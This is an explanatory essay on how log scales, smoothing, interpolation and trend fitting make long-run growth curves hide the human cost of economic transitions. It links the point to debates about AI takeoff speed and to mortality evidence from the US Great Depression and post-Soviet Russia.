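# What smooth growth curves hide about the human cost of economic transitions

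## Smooth growth curves and how they are used in arguments about AI

A long-run growth curve plots one economic quantity, usually output per person, over decades or centuries. For most rich countries the curve keeps rising, and slumps, wars and the collapse of whole trades cause at most a small dip. Economists draw these curves to show how much richer people have become. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use them to guess whether an economic upheaval caused by AI would be gradual or sudden, and whether people would have time to adjust. But the curves show only totals and averages, so a reader can't see in them what happened to a weaver who lost his trade in a bad decade, even though the data include his loss.

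### What the curves measure

Most of the charts plot real GDP per head, which is the value of a year's output (gross domestic product), corrected for price changes and divided by population. In the United States it was about $53,000 in 2013, roughly eight times the 1900 level, according to Macmillan's *Long-Run Economic Growth*, a chapter from one of the economist Paul Krugman's textbooks. GDP per head is an aggregate, a single number that sums or averages over a whole population. Another textbook caption, Macmillan's *Real GDP per Person in the U.S. Economy*, describes it as the income of "the average person", which is fine as long as the reader remembers that no actual person may have that income.

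Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which publishes the official American series, divides an index of real output by an index of the hours of everyone who works, including business owners and unpaid family members. Productivity in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Pay does not necessarily rise with productivity. Over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2026, the bureau reported, hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent after inflation, and workers' share of output was 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

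Arguments about AI also use a curve for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days.

How a growth curve looks depends partly on how it is drawn. On a log scale, equal distances stand for equal percentage changes, so the step from $5,000 to $10,000 is as tall as the step from $10,000 to $20,000. Smoothing replaces yearly values with averages, fitted trends or lines between distant years. For example, a straight line from a figure for 1820 to a figure for 1850 leaves out whatever happened in 1842. Both methods make long series easier to read, but they can also make a bad decade less visible.

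A transition is a period of years or decades in which a society replaces its main ways of producing goods and services and earning a living, as Britain did when it moved from hand spinning and weaving to textile factories. Its human cost is the income, work, health or years of life that people lose during it. For example, hand-loom weavers' pay fell once power looms could make the same cloth for less.

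### Charts on which the bad years disappear

Krugman's textbooks show American real GDP per head as a single rising line. In the caption in Macmillan's *Growth, the Long View*, he writes that growth has dwarfed the ups and downs of the business cycle and that recessions are "almost invisible", except for the one that began the Great Depression. In Macmillan's chapter on long-run growth, where the data run from 1900 to 2013, the caption includes a second exception, with the words "until 2007".

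Recessions are indeed almost invisible on the chart, and the chart makes a serious point. In 1955, when Americans thought themselves prosperous, only 37 percent of their homes had a washing machine and hardly any had air conditioning. The same chapter presents growth per head as the key to higher wages and a rising standard of living. It also advises students to keep separate models for the long run and the business cycle, because something good for one can be bad for the other. If households all try to save more, for example, they may cause a recession, even though more saving helps growth later. But the chart doesn't measure how much recessions mattered to the people who lived through them. They look almost invisible because the dips are small relative to a century of growth.

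Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the exercise further on his blog, Cold Takes. *The Great Depression, Recession and Stagnation in Full Historical Context* shows the world economy on one long chart, where even Krugman's exception, the Great Depression, is invisible. "I don't recommend putting things in perspective like this too often", Karnofsky wrote, though he thought it good occasionally.

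In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky showed how much the appearance of steady growth depends on the dates chosen. He drew two charts from the same historical data. One begins in 1950 and, on a log scale, looks like a straight line that could easily be extended into the future. The other begins in 5000 BC and looks jagged, with a slope that gets steeper over time. He took the longer chart as a warning against extending the line. At 2 percent a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy, so steady growth has to give way at some point to stagnation, explosive growth or collapse. To illustrate how little life changes from one year to the next, he compared 2019 with 2018, and explained in a footnote that he had skipped 2020 because the pandemic made it unusual. That is reasonable when describing a trend, but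 it also leaves out a year in which a great many people died.

An influential chart in arguments about AI shows British GDP. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, reproduced it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and asked in mock surprise where the Industrial Revolution had gone. "This is just a nice smooth exponential curve", he wrote. Exponential growth is growth by about the same percentage every year. The joke depends on readers knowing that the Industrial Revolution transformed how British people worked and where they lived.

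### What the smooth curve was supposed to prove

Alexander used the chart to explain a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. People in that field use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful, and have argued since at least 2008 about whether it would take decades or hours. In 2018 Christiano proposed a way to make the dispute precise. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year, and likewise over a complete eight-year interval before it first doubled in two years.

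If output doubles in T years, its average growth rate g satisfies (1 + g)ᵀ = 2. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3 percent growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19 percent a year and a one-year doubling needs 100 percent. Christiano was therefore predicting several years of growth at roughly seven times the present rate before any faster growth, which counts as the gradual scenario in this debate.

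According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano had two reasons for expecting AI to progress gradually. The first was that whenever engineers can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would already have been valuable. The second was that the historical record seems to fit this pattern. If even the Industrial Revolution left no kink in the curve of British GDP, a sudden jump from AI would break with precedent. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

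Alexander inferred from the gradual curve that in a slow takeoff, people would see that a frightening revolution was under way before matters got desperate. They would have time to test how weaker systems behave and to bring governments on board. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so everything would have to be ready beforehand. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put a 69 percent chance on Christiano's version, about four points lower than before the debate.

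Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, disputed the inference that if a growth curve is smooth, people will experience the change as smooth. Alexander illustrates this with an example. Suppose an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Afterwards, researchers who have found the right measure can draw a perfectly regular line through both years.

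In an exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that although someone looking back can always find a quantity that changed continuously, "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He gave the example of the first nuclear pile in Chicago, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical, yet produced next to no power. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80 percent slower. Yudkowsky expected world GDP to stay on trend until an abrupt end, partly because regulation would keep the earlier and milder products of AI out of the economy.

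He also doubted that a visible curve would lead anyone to prepare. He pointed out that Covid arrived in fairly smooth and locally predictable waves, yet regulators still moved slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more factories once they had most of the vaccine they needed for themselves. This objection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it would hold even if Christiano were right about the shape of the curve.

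Christiano answered that he was willing to predict gradual change in the number of jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and its performance on existing benchmarks. If none of those captured what mattered, Yudkowsky should propose a better measure. That is a fair demand. A commenter who writes as Gwern gave a partial reply, using the language model GPT-3, which sat close to the existing trend line on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern argued that nobody could have used that trend to predict the score at which a model would stop being a toy and become useful.

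The two men were arguing about the end of the world and gave little attention to job losses, but their disagreement is relevant here too. A smooth output curve supports conclusions about wages, health or mortality during a transition only if evidence about those outcomes shows that they move with output. Even if Christiano is right about everything, a gradual transition can still be harsh. Alexander made this point in a later post on Astral Codex Ten, remarking that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and you would not want to ski down it. He was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

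### The curve as comfort and as alarm

People who run AI companies now use the image of a smooth curve too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered it as reassurance in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that exponential progress looks vertical to anyone facing forward and flat to anyone looking back, "but it's one smooth curve", and that living through it would probably feel "impressive but manageable". He acknowledged that there would be "very hard parts like whole classes of jobs going away", but said the world would be getting richer so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before. He cited how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution as evidence that people will find new things to do.

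That last step is a historical claim, and it treats two questions as one. People in Britain did find new occupations after the Industrial Revolution, but an output curve can't show whether they were the same people who had lost the old ones, or how long those people waited for new ones.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, feels vertigo when he looks at the rising curve of AI performance. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) discussed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than forty AI benchmarks, and argued that performance grows "somewhat predictably" with the computing power and data that companies put in. With hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing facilities, he reasoned, some further progress is already locked in. He concluded that society should expect change beyond anything its members have lived through, and that a coordinated slowdown,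 if possible, would likely be good. A steady curve can therefore support comfort or alarm, depending on what the reader believes about how the change affects people's lives.

### Manheim's case that the transitions themselves were bad

One way to play down such alarm is to say that society has absorbed great technologies before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, though they say this does not understate its impact (essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, 2025). In *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, the risk researcher David Manheim (2026) accepts the comparison but argues that the two largest technological revolutions, agriculture and industry, harmed the vast majority of the people they immediately affected. He does not dispute the long-run benefits, but he objects that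 a summary of the net result leaves out the transition, which can last for generations.

In his account, agriculture brought more food and then about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. The powerful, meanwhile, gained from larger populations and from the wars those populations made possible. Industry did more for consumers, but its workers and their neighbours suffered from accidents, pollution and disease. Mortality rose in the middle of the nineteenth century, especially among children, until sanitation began to bring it down.

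Manheim acknowledges that two cases are few, and that they cannot test his thesis because they suggested it to him. His attempt to widen the sample is the weakest part of the essay. He asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, ironworking and the cluster of electricity, computing and telecommunications. It listed benefits when he asked about their near-term effects, then listed harms when he asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad for most of the people immediately affected. He admits that the second question was leading and that the chatbot's familiarity with his earlier work further biased the answer. The exercise shows only that someone can argue that each technology did such harm, not that the argument is right.

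He allows exceptions. Vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control brought immediate and lasting benefits, and refrigerators, washing machines and bicycles may have done the same. He argues that technologies are good when they directly provide something good, whereas those that change production and coordination, or add to the power of particular groups, tend to favour the already powerful first. He thinks AI is the second kind.

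His forecast is more modest than his title. He gives odds of 2:1 (about two in three) that if enthusiasts for human enhancement agree in 2040 that superintelligent AI has led to at least a moderately good future, there will also be widespread agreement that for some period AI was clearly doing more harm than good. He does not specify how bad or how long that period would be, and he concedes that it might last weeks instead of years.

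One commenter asserted that industrialisation had made wars and genocides much worse. Another asked whether even the Second World War had a higher death rate than agrarian societies did, and a third brought up the Thirty Years' War, in which hunger caused most of the deaths. Another objection was that even sanitation, the exception, did harm, because a country that gets it before productive farming ends up with more people than it can feed. Others doubted this mechanism and wanted evidence.

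The most damaging objection was that some of the harm Manheim attributes to industry may have existed earlier and simply moved to a new place. As one commenter pointed out, deaths had exceeded births in large cities since Roman times, and child labour was normal long before factories. The same commenter thought that electricity and telecommunications had spread much more smoothly, quickly benefiting those connected and doing little harm to those who waited. Someone replying on the thread conceded that electrification was arguable but maintained that the data very clearly showed harm from pollution in early industrial areas.

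These arguments draw on a view that most economists would recognise. The newsletter Slow Boring grants that the Industrial Revolution was massively disruptive and caused many stresses, but holds that it made people better off. On this view, blocking a new technology may protect one person's income but cannot make a society richer. The newsletter's optimism is limited, however, because it is based on the dynamics of the past 250 years.

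Both sides agree that the curve rose. They disagree about how much particular people lost while it rose, how long the losses lasted, and whether those people lived to share in the gains. The question is whether the historical evidence shows that smooth growth curves hide enough harm to change how people should read them, or that they fairly summarise a process whose gains outweighed the harm.

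## How log scales and smoothing shrink a bad decade

American output per head fell by almost a third between 1929 and 1933, yet the fall is a small notch on a chart covering two centuries. How large a slump looks depends on the axis, the range of years, any averaging or trend fitting, and, for the nineteenth century, how missing years are filled in. The log scale does less to hide the Great Depression than the other choices do, although critics tend to blame it.

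### What the axis does

Suppose output per head is Y before a slump and falls by a fraction d, to Y(1 − d). On a log axis the vertical distance between the two levels is

ln Y − ln[Y(1 − d)] = ln(1/(1 − d)).

On a log scale, the height of a fall depends only on its percentage size, so a 10 percent fall is as tall in 1830 as in 2030. Economists often multiply the difference in natural logs by 100 and call the units log points. A 10 percent fall is 10.5 log points, and a fall by half is 69.3.

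The best-known long series come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The blog Social Democracy 21st Century reproduces his yearly American figures in *US Real Per Capita GDP from 1870–2001* (2012). They show real GDP per head falling from $6,899 in 1929 to $4,777 in 1933, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power, a drop of 30.8 percent, or 36.8 log points. NBER's *Macroeconomic Crises Since 1870*, a summary of later research, puts the drop at 29 percent and the drop in consumer spending at 21 percent.

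The table in Reason's *R.I.P. Angus Maddison* lists Maddison's figures as about $1,300 for 1820 and $27,948 for 2001. A log axis that just fits both is a little over 300 log points tall. On a chart covering those 181 years, the fall during the Depression takes up about 12 percent of the height and four years, or 2 percent, of the width. On a linear axis starting at zero, it takes up less than 8 percent of the height, so the log scale makes the Depression look more than 50 percent taller.

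Other slumps in Maddison's series show the pattern:

| Slump | Fall in output per head | Share of linear chart's height | Share of log chart's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1892–94 | 11.1% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 1929–33 | 30.8% | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| 1944–47 | 27.9% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| 1973–75 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

On the linear chart, the slumps of the 1890s and the 1970s look about equally bad because each cut output per head by a little over $400. But $400 was a ninth of output per head in 1892 and only a fortieth in 1973. A small slump looks the same size on both axes when output per head is about a third of its final level, or roughly $9,000 here. Slumps that start below that level look larger on the log axis and those that start above it look smaller, so the criticism that log scales shrink slumps is right only for recent ones.

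The blog Conversable Economist points out that the recession of 2008–09 looks about as deep as the Great Depression on a linear chart of American output since 1790, but clearly shallower on a log chart. According to the official figures in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product*, total output in 2017 prices fell by $314 billion between 1929 and 1933, and by $432 billion between 2008 and 2009. The recent drop is therefore more than a third larger than the Depression's on a linear axis, even though the Depression's is nearly twelve times as large on a log axis.

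Log charts are the right tool for comparing growth rates, as an example from Conversable Economist shows. An economy that starts at 100 and adds 1 every year reaches 300 after two centuries. Its linear chart is a straight line, although its growth rate has dropped from 1 percent to a third of a percent. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by 1 percent every year reaches 731, and its linear chart curves upward as if growth were speeding up. On a log axis, the economy with the constant growth rate appears as a straight line, while the line for the slowing economy gradually flattens.

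However, the size of a dip is a poor guide to hardship on either chart. The fall in output of 1944–47 looks larger than the Depression on the linear chart and almost as large on the log chart, but it came from the end of war production. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, compared output with consumer spending and found that American consumer spending stayed fairly stable through the war, with its main declines in the early 1920s and early 1930s.

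### What the range does

The range a chart covers affects how large a slump looks more than the choice of a log scale does. On a log chart of only the years 1929 to 1941, the American fall to 1933 fills about two-thirds of the height and a third of the width, so it is easy to see. The share of the height that a fall takes up is ln(1/(1 − d)), where d is the fraction lost, divided by the natural log of the ratio between the highest and lowest values on the axis. Each extra century of growth therefore makes an old slump look smaller. Barro and Ursúa drew 24 countries on one common log axis, from $245 to $59,900, which makes the countries easy to compare but leaves the American Depression between 6 and 7 percent of the height.

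Extending a chart's range shrinks a past slump more on a linear scale than on a log scale. If American output per head doubled again, the Depression's share of the linear chart would halve, to under 4 percent, while its share of the log chart would fall only from 12 percent to 10.

A very large slump still shows on a long log chart. The R Documentation notes for the *USGDPpresidents* dataset describe a log plot of American output per head from 1790 to 2015 and list the fall of 1929–32 among the few features that stand out. Medium-sized slumps disappear. A 10 percent fall, which counts as a crisis by Barro and Ursúa's definition, takes up about 3 percent of the height of the chart from 1820 to 2001, or about three millimetres if the chart is ten centimetres tall.

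### What averaging does

Averaging shrinks slumps far more than either axis does. Suppose output per head runs below its trend for seven years, by 8, 16, 24, 32, 24, 16 and 8 log points, and is on trend in all other years. The worst year's gap of 32 log points means output is 27 percent below trend. An 11-year centred average replaces each year's figure with the mean of that year, the five before it and the five after. For the worst year, this window covers all seven bad years and four normal ones, so the gap shrinks from 32 log points to 128/11, or about 11.6. A 21-year average cuts it to 128/21, or about 6.1. If the chart-maker draws a line from the last normal year before the slump to the first normal year after it, the gap is zero.

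The seven gaps add up to 128 log points, or roughly 1.3 years' output (about 1.15 years of trend output after converting each gap into a percentage). A moving average preserves this total but spreads it over more years. With the 11-year window, seventeen years show a shortfall, including five before the slump begins. The straight line doesn't show the loss at all.

Smoothing has the same effect on Maddison's American figures. They fell 31 percent in four years, but their 11-year average falls only 5.4 percent over eight years, from a peak in 1926, well before the crash, to a low in 1934. The 21-year average even rises every year from 1929 to 1933, because its window reaches back into the poorer 1910s and forward towards the wartime boom.

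Decade averages can mislead even more. Social Democracy 21st Century calculates average yearly growth of 1.27 percent for 1921–30 and 1.54 percent for 1931–40, so the decade with the worst of the Depression comes out ahead of the one with the boom. This is partly because the first decade includes the 10 percent fall of 1930 and the second includes the recovery. Averaging yearly growth rates also overstates growth in a volatile decade. A 20 percent fall followed by a 20 percent rise averages zero but leaves output 4 percent lower. Compound growth from 1930 to 1940 was about 1.2 percent a year. A chart with points only at 1920, 1930 and 1940 would leave out the Depression and show a steady climb from $5,552 to $6,213 to $7,010.

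Adding up the yearly shortfalls gives a better idea of the size of the loss. In Maddison's series, output per head stayed below its 1929 level for ten years, and the shortfalls add up to about 1.7 years of 1929 output. That assumes output per head would not otherwise have grown. Rhode and Sutch, in *Estimates of National Product before 1929*, put the long-run growth rate at a stable 1.7 percent a year. Measured against growth at that rate from 1929, the loss up to 1941 comes to about 2.6 years of output. This larger figure is probably too high, since 1929 was the top of a boom.

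The apparent length of the slump also depends on which series is used. Total output in FRED's table was back above its 1929 level by 1936, but Maddison's output per head was not until 1940. Part of that gap is due to population growth, and the rest is due to differences between the two sets of estimates.

### What happens to years without data

The calculations so far rely on having a real figure for every year. Williamson points out in *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928* that nobody had defined GDP or collected GDP data before the 1930s. Historians have to rebuild earlier figures from sources that served other purposes. For the United States before 1909, they start from benchmark years, about one per decade, for which a census gives good coverage. They then interpolate, estimating the years in between from whatever yearly data survive or from an assumption.

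In Williamson's series, which supplied the charts on Conversable Economist, much of the economy moves up and down with a yearly index of industrial production, but farm output and the value of housing grow at a constant rate from one benchmark to the next. A failed harvest between two benchmarks therefore does not appear in the series for farm output. If the harvest fails in a benchmark year, the interpolation spreads the loss over the decades on either side.

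The economic historian Robert Gallman produced the work behind most estimates of U.S. national product in the nineteenth century. Rhode and Sutch report that for the years before the Civil War, he estimated services, about 24 percent of national product, as a smooth series between benchmarks, and firewood, another 6 percent, as a straight line. A sudden slump in nearly a third of the economy therefore could not appear in his figures. He made no yearly estimates for most of the 1860s because he had no data he trusted for interpolation. He never published his yearly figures, for fear that others would use them to study slumps. Rhode (2002) published them in *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909* and asked users to attach a warning: "These data were not constructed for analysis as annual series."

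Social Democracy 21st Century's *Real US GDP 1870–2001* (2015) reports that American output grows by 3.98 percent in every year from 1871 to 1890 in Maddison's published figures. Maddison cites the economists Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon as his source for those years, but their growth figures range from −0.6 percent in 1874 to 12.3 percent in 1879. The blogger could find no explanation for the discrepancy. Dividing Balke and Gordon's output by Maddison's population suggests that output per head fell in six of those twenty years, including by about 3 percent in 1874, while Maddison's series shows no fall in any of them.

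Interpolation can also exaggerate slumps. The economist Christina Romer argued that the standard American series does this for the years before the First World War, because it relies on the output of physical goods, which swings more than that of services. Balke and Gordon added data on transport, trade and building, and found swings as large as those in the standard series. Rhode and Sutch consider the dispute unresolved. Settling it would require new historical evidence, so the yearly swings of the nineteenth century may have been larger or smaller than current estimates.

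War and collapse tend to stop the collection of statistics, so growth data mostly understate the worst catastrophes. Barro and Ursúa went through Maddison's data country by country and found that he tended to fill gaps with doubtful assumptions, especially during major crises. He assumed a smooth trend for Mexico from 1910 to 1919, through a revolution and a civil war, and drew a straight line through Germany's figures for 1944 to 1946. Malaysia and Singapore have no figures for the Second World War, and Barro and Ursúa left both countries out, since counting them as crisis-free would have made disasters look rarer than they were. With better data, they counted 152 falls in GDP per head of at least 10 percent across 36 countries since 1870, averaging 21 to 22 percent.

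Older famines are even harder to find. In *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, Maddison (2003) assumed that French income per head stagnated in the second half of the seventeenth century because of hunger crises and almost continuous war. The assumption is reasonable for a half-century average, but it turns those crises into a flat line. For Africa before 1950, he gave population figures only for a few dates, such as 1870 and 1913. A line between those two dates doesn't show any famine in the 43 years between them.

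Later researchers have expanded Maddison's database from 158 observations for the years before 1820 to close to 2,800, and the current version uses yearly estimates wherever they exist, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*. The database's compilers still warn that no official statistics before 1900 fully cover the components of GDP.

### Trends, and losses that never close

To fit a trend, an economist usually writes

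ln Yₜ = a + gt + eₜ,

where g is the growth rate and eₜ is whatever the line fails to explain in year t. A computer then picks the a and g that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Statisticians often call the errors noise. If the aim is to estimate g, treating a slump as noise is sensible, because four bad years barely change the slope of a line through two centuries. But the errors around such a line always add up to zero. The fit sets the losses of a slump against above-trend years elsewhere in the series, even if those good years came decades later and benefited other people.

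The word "noise" also suggests that the economy soon returns to its trend line. The American economy more or less did. Barro and Ursúa describe a "ruler test" in which a ruler laid along the American data from before 1914 also runs along the data from after 1950. They add that the United States is almost unique in passing it. Even Canada's data, which come close, are statistically inconsistent with a fixed trend. The American chart, which appears most often in English-language textbooks, is therefore unusually reassuring.

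Elsewhere, losses have lasted much longer. *Recovery from economic disasters*, which uses Barro and Ursúa's definition of a disaster, finds that the average output loss rises above 26 percent in the first few years and stays above 20 percent for as long as 20 years. Full recovery takes more than 50 years. At 20 percent a year, the losses in the first two decades alone add up to about four years' output. The disasters include two world wars, so these averages are a poor forecast for a technological transition, but they undermine the assumption that output normally recovers from a dip.

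A lasting loss is also harder to see than a temporary one. A temporary dip leaves a notch in the curve, but after a permanent loss, growth returns to its old rate and the curve runs parallel to its former path, only lower. Comparing growth rates before and after the loss will show no damage, and fitting a new trend to the later years will give a gap of zero. Yet within 26 years, a permanent gap of 5 log points, less than 2 percent of the height of the chart from 1820 to 2001, adds up to a larger total loss than the whole seven-year slump in the example above.

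## What two depressions did to people: the United States in the 1930s and Russia in the 1990s

The depth of a slump is a poor guide to how many people die. American output per head fell by 31 percent between 1929 and 1933. On official figures, Russian output fell by a little over a third between 1990 and 1994, and by about 40 percent by 1998. The first four years of the two slumps would look much alike on a log chart. Yet life expectancy rose by six years in the United States during the slump, while it fell by more than six years for Russian men.

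### How many Americans were out of work

Stanley Lebergott, the economist behind the standard yearly series, put American unemployment at 3.2 percent in 1929 and 25.2 percent in 1933. In his figures the rate then comes down so slowly that it is still 17 percent in 1936. Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, traced much of this slowness to a definition. Lebergott had followed the Census Bureau in counting people on federal work relief as unemployed. They included millions who worked, mostly in construction, for the Works Progress Administration and similar New Deal programmes. Darby counted them as employed:

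| Year | Unemployment, Lebergott | Unemployment, Darby |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1933 | 25.2% | 24.3% |
| 1936 | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| 1938 | 19.1% | 12.5% |
| 1940 | 14.6% | 9.6% |

In 1936, for example, Lebergott counted 9.03 million people as unemployed in a labour force of 53.0 million. Excluding the 3.65 million who held emergency jobs leaves 5.38 million, or 10.1 percent. The 1933 peak hardly changes because the federal programmes had barely started.

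Lebergott made this choice because he wanted to measure the lack of regular work, and he contrasted American practice with that of Germany in the 1930s, which counted people in labour camps as employed. Darby objected that the emergency jobs took 24 to 40 hours a week, and that someone who has accepted a job and stopped looking for another is not unemployed in the usual sense. As a monetarist, he also had a stake in the answer, because the high unemployment of the later 1930s was the main evidence against the monetarist view that an economy returns to full employment if nothing new disturbs it.

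Lebergott's series measures how many normal jobs were missing, and Darby's measures how many people had no work. Neither measures how badly off people were. The average emergency worker earned $595 in 1936, about half the $1,184 that a full-time employee earned, but Lebergott's series treats emergency workers as if they earned nothing and Darby's treats them as if they earned an ordinary wage.

Both series also leave out the losses of people who kept their jobs but worked fewer hours. The Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* (2009) gives the deep fall in hours and earnings as one reason why being out of work was different in the 1930s than in 2009. It also notes that fewer families had a second earner during the Depression, and that the modern safety net did not exist when it began.

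Some of the best-known evidence of hunger comes from the photographer Dorothea Lange, who documented migrant farm workers in California for a federal agency. Lange later recalled that the woman in her "Migrant Mother" picture had just sold her car's tyres to buy food, and said her family was eating frozen vegetables from nearby fields and birds the children had killed (reprinted in Live Science's *Recession May Boost Life Expectancy*). Researchers at the time also reported more malnutrition among the poor, and more infant deaths in some areas with very high unemployment. They were puzzled that infant mortality was falling in the country as a whole.

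### Why the Depression did not raise the death rate

Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009), in *Life and death during the Great Depression*, compared yearly changes in American death rates with yearly changes in output and unemployment from 1920 to 1940. Their main measure was life expectancy at birth, the average time a newborn would live if that year's death rates never changed. It rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933. Death rates fell at almost all ages. The gain was largest for nonwhite Americans, at about eight years, from 45.7 to 53.8 for males and from 47.8 to 56.0 for females. Of the six major causes of death studied, only suicide became more common, and it accounted for less than 2 percent of deaths.

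The pattern held in other years too. Mortality tended to peak in years of strong growth, such as 1923, 1926, 1929 and 1936, and to fall in recessions. The correlation between economic growth and the yearly gain in life expectancy was −0.54. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux summarised the relationship in an equation,

Δe = 0.88 − 0.20g,

where Δe is the year's change in life expectancy, in years, and g is that year's growth in output, in percent. With no growth, life expectancy rises by 0.88 years. With growth of 5 percent it falls by 0.12 years, and when output shrinks by 5 percent it rises by 1.88.

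The equation is only a rough guide. Output shrank by 9.0, 6.5, 14.0 and 1.4 percent in the four years from 1930 to 1933, so the equation predicts a total gain in life expectancy of 9.7 years. The actual gain was 6.2 years, and even that is inflated because the starting point, 1929, was a bad year for health. With only 21 yearly observations, the true effect of a percentage point of growth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34 years.

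People could be healthier in a slump than in a boom for several reasons. Traffic deaths dropped sharply in 1932, when people drove less. Studies of later periods link economic expansions to more smoking and drinking, less sleep, more injuries at work and dirtier air. But road accidents caused only 2.4 percent of deaths in 1930, and national figures can't show whether health improved most in the places that lost the most income.

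A later study examined that question using deaths from 30 causes in 114 cities and 36 states between 1929 and 1937. The researchers used bank closures to measure how hard the Depression had hit each state, because banks could not operate across state lines. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, states with more closures had more suicides and fewer deaths in motor accidents, but closures had no significant link with other causes of death. This makes it doubtful that the slump produced the six-year gain. Tuberculosis and infant deaths had already been falling for years, and probably kept falling for reasons that had little to do with output. The two studies agree that the Depression brought no general rise in deaths.

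### Harm that appeared after age fifty

Life expectancy reflects only the deaths of the current year, so it doesn't show harm that takes decades to appear. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux looked for effects delayed by up to three years and found none. They also cited a 2007 study by Cutler, Miller and Norton, which found no link between being born during the Depression and chronic illness or disability in old age.

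In *The Influence of Early-Life Economic Shocks on Aging Outcomes*, Duque and Schmitz (2021) returned to the same survey of older Americans but compared states, using a yearly wage index for each, where the earlier study had compared large regions. In Illinois, wages halved between 1929 and 1933 and did not regain their old level until after 1940. In Washington, DC, they fell by 20 percent and were above their 1929 level by 1935. Regional averages hide much of this variation, which may be why the earlier study found nothing.

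Their sample was 7,352 people born between 1929 and 1940, whom the survey had interviewed repeatedly from 1992. For each person, they took the wage index in the state of birth for the year before birth, to approximate conditions during pregnancy, and the index's average from birth to age six. They then tested whether people born in harder-hit states and years were worse off after 50 than others. Their method, difference-in-differences, adjusts for permanent differences between states and for changes that affected every state alike.

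Wages during pregnancy mattered most. A fall of 20 points in the index, about half the national decline between 1929 and 1933, went with these changes in later life:

- a score combining schooling, work, income and wealth was 0.16 standard deviations lower
- a score for diabetes, heart trouble, stroke and high blood pressure was 0.25 standard deviations higher
- a score for difficulty with everyday tasks such as dressing, bathing and shopping was 0.19 standard deviations higher

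These effects are moderate. If scores followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.25 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 60th percentile. In a separate estimate, people whose state had wages 20 points higher before they were born stayed in the labour force 1.2 years longer.

The result is more believable because wages two or three years before birth had no effect, as one would expect if conditions during pregnancy were the cause. The survey also missed anyone who had died before it began, and less educated women were less likely to have a child during the slump. Both would tend to hide harm, so Duque and Schmitz regard their estimates as lower bounds. However, the effects on work and wealth grew larger and more significant as they added control variables, so the headline figure depends partly on the choice of controls. Comparing states also cannot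 detect harm that every state shared.

Later work supports these findings. *Early-Life Exposure to the Great Depression and Long-Term Health and Economic Outcomes* (2025), the published version by Duque and Schmitz, reports that the effects grow as the survivors age. *Early-Life Economic Conditions and Old-Age Mortality* (2023), by Duque, Fletcher and colleagues, uses bank deposits per head in each county instead of wages. An increase of one standard deviation in deposits around the time of birth was associated with about 1.7 more months of life in old age. The effect is small for one person, but it applies to a whole generation and could not have shown up in the death rates of 1933.

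### Who died in Russia

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991. In January 1992 the Russian government freed most prices, and soon afterwards it began to sell or give away state enterprises. Male life expectancy fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, according to *Autopsy on an Empire* (Brainerd and Cutler, 2005). Women lost 3.3 years. Men had regained more than half of their loss by 1998, but they lost most of that gain after a financial crisis, and in 2002 their life expectancy was 58.5.

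In Russia the death rate rose by 74 percent among men aged 35 to 44 but by only 14 percent among those aged 75 to 84, and infant mortality fell, whereas economic shocks tend to kill mainly infants and the old. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for 42 percent of the increase in Russian male deaths, and a third came from accidents, alcohol poisoning, murder, suicide and other violence. Between 1995 and 2001, 1.86 percent of people aged 30 to 55 with only primary schooling died each year, eight times the rate among those with higher education.

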